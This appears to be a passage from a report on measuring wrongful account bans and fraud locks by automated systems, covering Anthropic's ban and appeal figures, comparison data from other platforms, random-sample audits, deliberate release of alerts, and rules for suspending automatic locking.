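Anthropic's published figures show how little can be learned from appeals alone. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that the company's enforcement systems use classifiers, which are versions of its Claude model meant to detect particular kinds of rule-breaking. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) covers bans for breaking its usage policy, its terms or its rules on where Claude is available. These bans are more like account closures than locks after a stolen password, but wrongful ones are just as hard to measure. The table also uses the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

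| | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans | 1.1 million | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 36,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Reversals | 1,500 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.3% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 4.2% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Neither of the last two rows shows the share of bans that were wrong. The 10.6% covers only users who appealed, and an honest user probably has more reason to appeal than a spammer with hundreds of accounts. That would make the figure too high for bans in general. It could also be too low, because reviewers may have rejected valid appeals or not yet decided some of them.

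Treating 0.4% as the overall share of wrongful bans means assuming that all of the roughly 11 million bans without an appeal were right. If 1% of those were wrong, the overall share would be 1.3%, and if 5% were wrong, it would be 5.2%. Since only 3.5% of bans led to an appeal, reversals couldn't have exceeded 3.5% of bans even if every ban had been a mistake.

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. Anthropic gives no reason. A new classifier or a faulty rule may have banned many honest users. Bans may also have risen because Anthropic gained users, faced a wave of fake accounts or enforced its rules more strictly. Appeals may have succeeded more often because reviewers became more lenient or cleared a backlog from 2025, or because more people with strong cases appealed. Anthropic may also have changed how it counts.

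The figures are more useful as a minimum count of mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that if every reversal corrects a real mistake, there are at least as many mistakes as reversals, even if the people who appealed were unrepresentative. A company can compare this minimum with a target it set in advance. If Anthropic had promised that at most 0.1% of its bans would be wrong, its limit for the first half of 2026 would have been 11,400 mistakes. 42,000 reversals would show that it had missed the target, unless more than 73% of them were something else, such as second chances for users who had broken the rules.

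The test requires that the reversals be of the same bans the company is counting. Anthropic doesn't say whether its figures meet this condition, and it doesn't publish a target with them. Passing the test would also prove little, since a company can reduce its reversals by rejecting more appeals.

### Figures from other services

Appeals to social media companies seem to succeed more often. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, approved 42% of appeals from EU users in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates. These figures combine decisions about posts with decisions about accounts, so they are a poor benchmark for Anthropic's 10.6%.

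Appeals Centre Europe, an outside dispute body certified under the Digital Services Act, reports on suspended accounts separately in its *Transparency Report* (2026). By March 2026 it had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions, but platforms had supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150, and it overturned 35% of those suspensions. If a platform sends nothing, the centre can decide for the user by default. Across all types of dispute, it overturned 59% of the decisions it could review. Including default decisions, where nobody had examined the content, would raise this to 88%. The centre doesn't take cases about hacked accounts, so its figures don't cover locks after a suspected takeover.

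Meta measures its errors more directly, but for content rather than accounts. *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers re-examine random samples of the content Meta acted on, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, which means about 9% of actions on Facebook and 8% on Instagram were wrong.

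Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a far smaller figure, with less than 0.1% of content wrongly removed. The two figures are compatible because the smaller one is a share of everything users posted, not of what Meta removed. Similarly, a bank could report that it wrongly locks only 0.1% of its customers' accounts even if half of its locks are wrong.

EU law requires platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, but Agarwal and colleagues note that it doesn't define accuracy. If accuracy meant the share of decisions that nobody overturned, Anthropic's bans would score 99.6%. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025. Some of these reports include recall, the share of violating content that a system catches. Facebook reported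 100% accuracy and 52% recall, while YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall for users' content. Accuracy can be this high despite low recall when almost all content is harmless.

Better figures on disabled accounts may become available. In *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*, McConnell calls on platforms to publish detailed data on the accounts they disable and to tell users whether AI was involved. McConnell, who sits on the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions, also writes that users often can't appeal at all.

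### Investigating a random sample

A bank can estimate its wrongful locks by choosing locked accounts at random and investigating each one fully, whether or not the owner appealed. Suppose it investigates 500 and finds that 40 of the locks were wrong, which is 8%. Another sample would give a slightly different result. The typical size of that variation is:

√(0.08 × 0.92 ÷ 500) = 1.2 percentage points

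A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction. The Wilson method, which is more reliable for small percentages, gives about 6% to 11%. If the bank locked 20,000 accounts that year, between about 1,200 and 2,100 of the locks were probably wrong.

Like the analysts, investigators should reach a conclusion before they see the detector's score. Some cases will remain unclear, for example because the owner doesn't reply. If the bank can't resolve 60 of the 500, the wrongful share in the sample could be from 8% to 20%. The bank should report that range instead of counting everyone who didn't reply as an attacker.

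An audit will also confirm the original wrongful locks if its investigators share the analysts' belief that hesitant speech is a sign of fraud.

Each type of response needs its own sample. Suppose 5% of a bank's 10,000 ordinary locks are wrong, and so are 40% of its 500 freezes. The overall error rate is 6.7%, and applying it to the freezes would give an estimate of 33 wrongful freezes when there are really 200. Meta avoids this problem by measuring precision separately for each type of violation before adding up the mistakes, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025).

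### Letting some alerts through on purpose

Investigating a refused £30 payment may cost more than the payment is worth. The bank can instead randomly let through a few small payments it would otherwise refuse and wait to see whether anyone reports fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends similar randomness in choosing which claims to investigate, so that investigators occasionally check even low-scoring claims.

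Suppose the bank would normally refuse 10,000 payments under £50 each month, worth £30 on average. As a test, it lets a random 2% through, and 40 of those 200 turn out to be fraud. The precision of the refusals is about 20%, with a 95% interval of 15% to 26%, and the test costs £1,200 in stolen money. If a refusal costs an honest customer £10, refusing one of these payments costs £8 on average (80% of £10) and letting it through costs £6 (20% of £30). Letting them all through would save about £20,000 a month. At the top of the interval, the two choices would cost about the same, so a larger test might be worthwhile.

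Victims need time to notice and report a theft. Tan and colleagues waited two weeks before using an outcome, and Qu and colleagues waited at least a month. The result also applies only to small payments, because thieves who go after £5,000 may behave differently. The bank can hold large payments and investigate them fully.

Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, weighs losses of this kind against the better decisions that learning from them allows later. In the simplest version of his model, the best policy becomes stricter as results accumulate. A bank could likewise release more payments at first and fewer later, though it shouldn't stop releasing them entirely, because fraud changes.

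Many people will object that the bank is knowingly exposing customers to theft, without their consent, to improve its software. One reply is that the bank already lets through some fraud, because it allows every payment that scores below its threshold, and that the honest people whose payments it refuses didn't consent to that either. This reply is only partly convincing, since the bank has a specific reason to suspect the payments it would be releasing.

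Deliberate release is easier to defend if the amounts are small and the bank refunds any loss immediately and in full. The bank should exclude vulnerable customers. It should also exclude suspected scams, because a refund doesn't undo all the harm of a scam. It should limit releases per account, since a thief who tried 100 small payments at a 2% release rate would otherwise get two through on average. It shouldn't unlock accounts at random, because a thief could then take far more than £50.

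The planned EU duty to suspend suspicious payments would further limit the alerts a bank could release to those too weak to trigger the duty.

### Following up released customers

The bank should also monitor accounts after unlocking them, for example for 90 days. A fraud report soon after the unlock may mean that an attacker passed the identity check. A second wrongful lock suggests that the bank unlocked the account without correcting whatever had set off the detector.

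If nobody reports anything, the customer was probably honest, but this isn't certain, because the risk software in *Argo-Bench* missed some thieves. The bank should fully investigate a few randomly chosen released accounts before it uses released accounts as examples of honest behaviour.

### What to report

The bank should report five measures for each response and each group of users.

| Measure | How to count it | Mistake to avoid |
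|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of a random sample that were real attacks, with the interval and the number of unresolved cases | Treating silence as guilt |
| Time locked out | Median for honest customers, and the time that the slowest tenth exceed | Leaving out accounts that are still locked |
| Reversals | Of the locks imposed in a given month, how many owners appealed and how many won | Dividing this month's reversals by this month's locks |
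| Alert expiry | Share of alerts that reached the deadline without a review | Recording these alerts as cleared |
| Repeat locks | Share of released customers locked again within 90 days, and how many of those locks were wrong | Counting locks without counting the people affected |

Separate figures for each group can reveal problems that don't show up in the totals. In a simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), a change in the data moved wrongful refusals from some groups of customers to others. The overall refusal rate and fraud losses barely changed, so a monitor tracking fraud losses raised no alarm.

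A general sample of 500 locks may include too few people from a small group. If it includes 25 customers with a speech impairment and 4 of their locks were wrong, the rate is 16%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%. The bank needs to sample more heavily from small groups to find out whether their locks are wrong more often than other customers' locks.

### When to suspend automatic locks

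Before launch, the bank should set a limit on the share of automatic locks that are wrongful. It should suspend automatic locking if the upper end of the latest audit's 95% interval is above that limit. With a limit of 10%, the bank would have to suspend locking after the audit of 500 accounts, because the interval reaches almost 11%. If it investigates another 500 accounts and again finds 40 wrongful locks, the interval for all 1,000 accounts is 6.5% to 9.8%, and automatic locking can resume.

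This rule puts the burden of proof on the software. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* uses a similar rule that also allows for the age of the evidence. If the limit is 5% and an audit of 59 locks finds none wrongful, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate was below the limit at the time. If the rate could have risen by two percentage points since then, the bank needs to audit 99 locks with the same result, and if it could have risen by four, 299.

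That paper simulated audits on public data. The evidence justified automatic blocking in only one of three main data sets, although it supported a lot of automatic approval in all three. Small audits could also create more work than they saved. On one set of online payments, auditing 5% left people reviewing 27% of all payments, because the audit provided too little evidence to automate more. Auditing 10% reduced this to 23%, but auditing 30% raised it to 38%.

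Audits take weeks, so the bank also needs faster warnings. It can tell from reversals that it has broken its limit on wrongful locks before all the appeals are in. If it locks 1,000 accounts in a week and its limit is 10%, the 101st reversal puts it over. A sudden burst of locks should also stop the software, as the Entra lockouts showed. At Meta, a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025, which a six-month average could easily hide.

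While automatic locks are suspended, the software can still use holds and step-up checks, and it can record which accounts it would have locked. The bank can then investigate a random sample of those accounts to decide whether the software is ready to lock accounts automatically again.
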